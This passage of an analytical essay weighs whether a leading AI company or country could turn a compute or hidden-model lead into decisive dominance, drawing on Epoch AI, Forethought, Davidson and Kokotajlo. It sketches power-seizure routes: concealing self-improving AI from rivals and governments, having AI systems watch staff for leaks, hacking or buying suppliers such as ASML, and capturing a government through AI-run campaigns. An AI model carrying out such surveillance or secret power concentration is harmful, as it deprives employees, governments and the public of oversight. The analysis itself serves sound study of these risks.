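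Companies with more chips can also use discoveries made by companies with fewer. They may even gain more from them, because some algorithms work best in large training runs. Epoch AI expects the difference in chips to matter more once AI does much of the research, since a company with more chips can then run more artificial researchers. This could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. It would separate the largest companies from the rest, but might not put any one of them ahead of the others.

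### Leads that rivals can't see

All these estimates compare released models, but a company may do its research with copies of a better model that it hasn't released. If the leading company waits three months before releasing a finished model and its rival releases immediately, a four-month gap between the releases means a seven-month gap between the finished models. If both companies wait equally long, the two gaps are the same. Outsiders usually don't know how long each company waits.

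A company whose AI was improving itself very rapidly might have good reasons to hide it. Rivals who found out might work harder or try to steal the weights, and a government might take control of the project or shut it down. Using copies in place of human researchers would also make the secret easier to keep. Copies can't go to a journalist, and the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. A few people could direct thousands of them, while other AI systems watched the staff for leaks.

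A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it may look the same whether the copies in it serve customers or do research. The company might pay for the research by selling older models. If an employee warned the public, many people might dismiss the warning as hype, because they have heard exaggerated claims about AI. They would be more likely to believe someone who produced internal records or showed that the AI had caused harm.

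A company may also be unable to keep such a secret for long. It may have to show investors its progress to raise enough money, and it may need many customers' data to train its best models. Foreign intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to spy on it. Secrecy also matters less if several companies reach the same stage at about the same time. A hidden lead of a few months is therefore plausible, but it would be decisive only if the company could use it to gain an advantage that rivals couldn't undo when they found out.

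### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Whoever has better software must use it to gain control over physical things before they can dominate anyone. According to an appendix in Forethought's essay, a single company would first need a monopoly on the best AI to outgrow the rest of the world economically. Then, before another company caught up, it would have to acquire more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

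The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its factories and robots can build more of themselves and double in value every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, just enough to exceed the world's current total. Forethought originally expected a doubling to take about a year, and at that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. In the essay, Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, because it would begin after AI had improved far beyond human level, but still calls the outcome unlikely.

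The company would also need the cooperation of other firms, or a way round them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo answered that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson agreed that there was more than a 5% chance that AI would transform industry that rapidly, but he remained less confident than Kokotajlo that one country would outgrow the others.

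A country starts with far more land, factories and electricity than a company. Forethought's essay argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a country or alliance that produces more than half of the world's output could eventually outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter today, so if it stopped trading and everyone else had the same technology, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A lead in AI might raise its share above half. But to stay ahead, it would have to stop its companies from selling advanced technology abroad, even though those sales would make it richer.

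Kokotajlo thought that even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow the rest of the world. In his first example, Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew it because the United States would probably catch up quickly, and replaced it with one in which the United States needed six more months to develop superintelligence. The new example makes his conclusion much less surprising, because it assumes that the United States can't use its extra computing power to shorten the delay.

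Both versions also assume that nobody attacks Israel or cuts off its trade. Forethought's essay likewise sets aside whether other countries would use force. These are large assumptions, since a government that sees another country or company about to outgrow it has strong reasons to act while it still can. Kokotajlo replies that a company needn't fight its government if it can gain control of it, for example through lobbying and political campaigns run with AI's help. That would take skills beyond AI research.

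Rivals could also pool their AI research. In 2019, Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, because research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. The objection is weaker when copies do most of the research. If Birch and Cedar trust each other, Cedar can run Birch's model, and their copies can exchange notes, tools and changes to their weights as if they belonged to one project. Two laboratories that each had half as many chips as Ash would together have the same number. They would have to agree on who controls the results, possibly in very little time.
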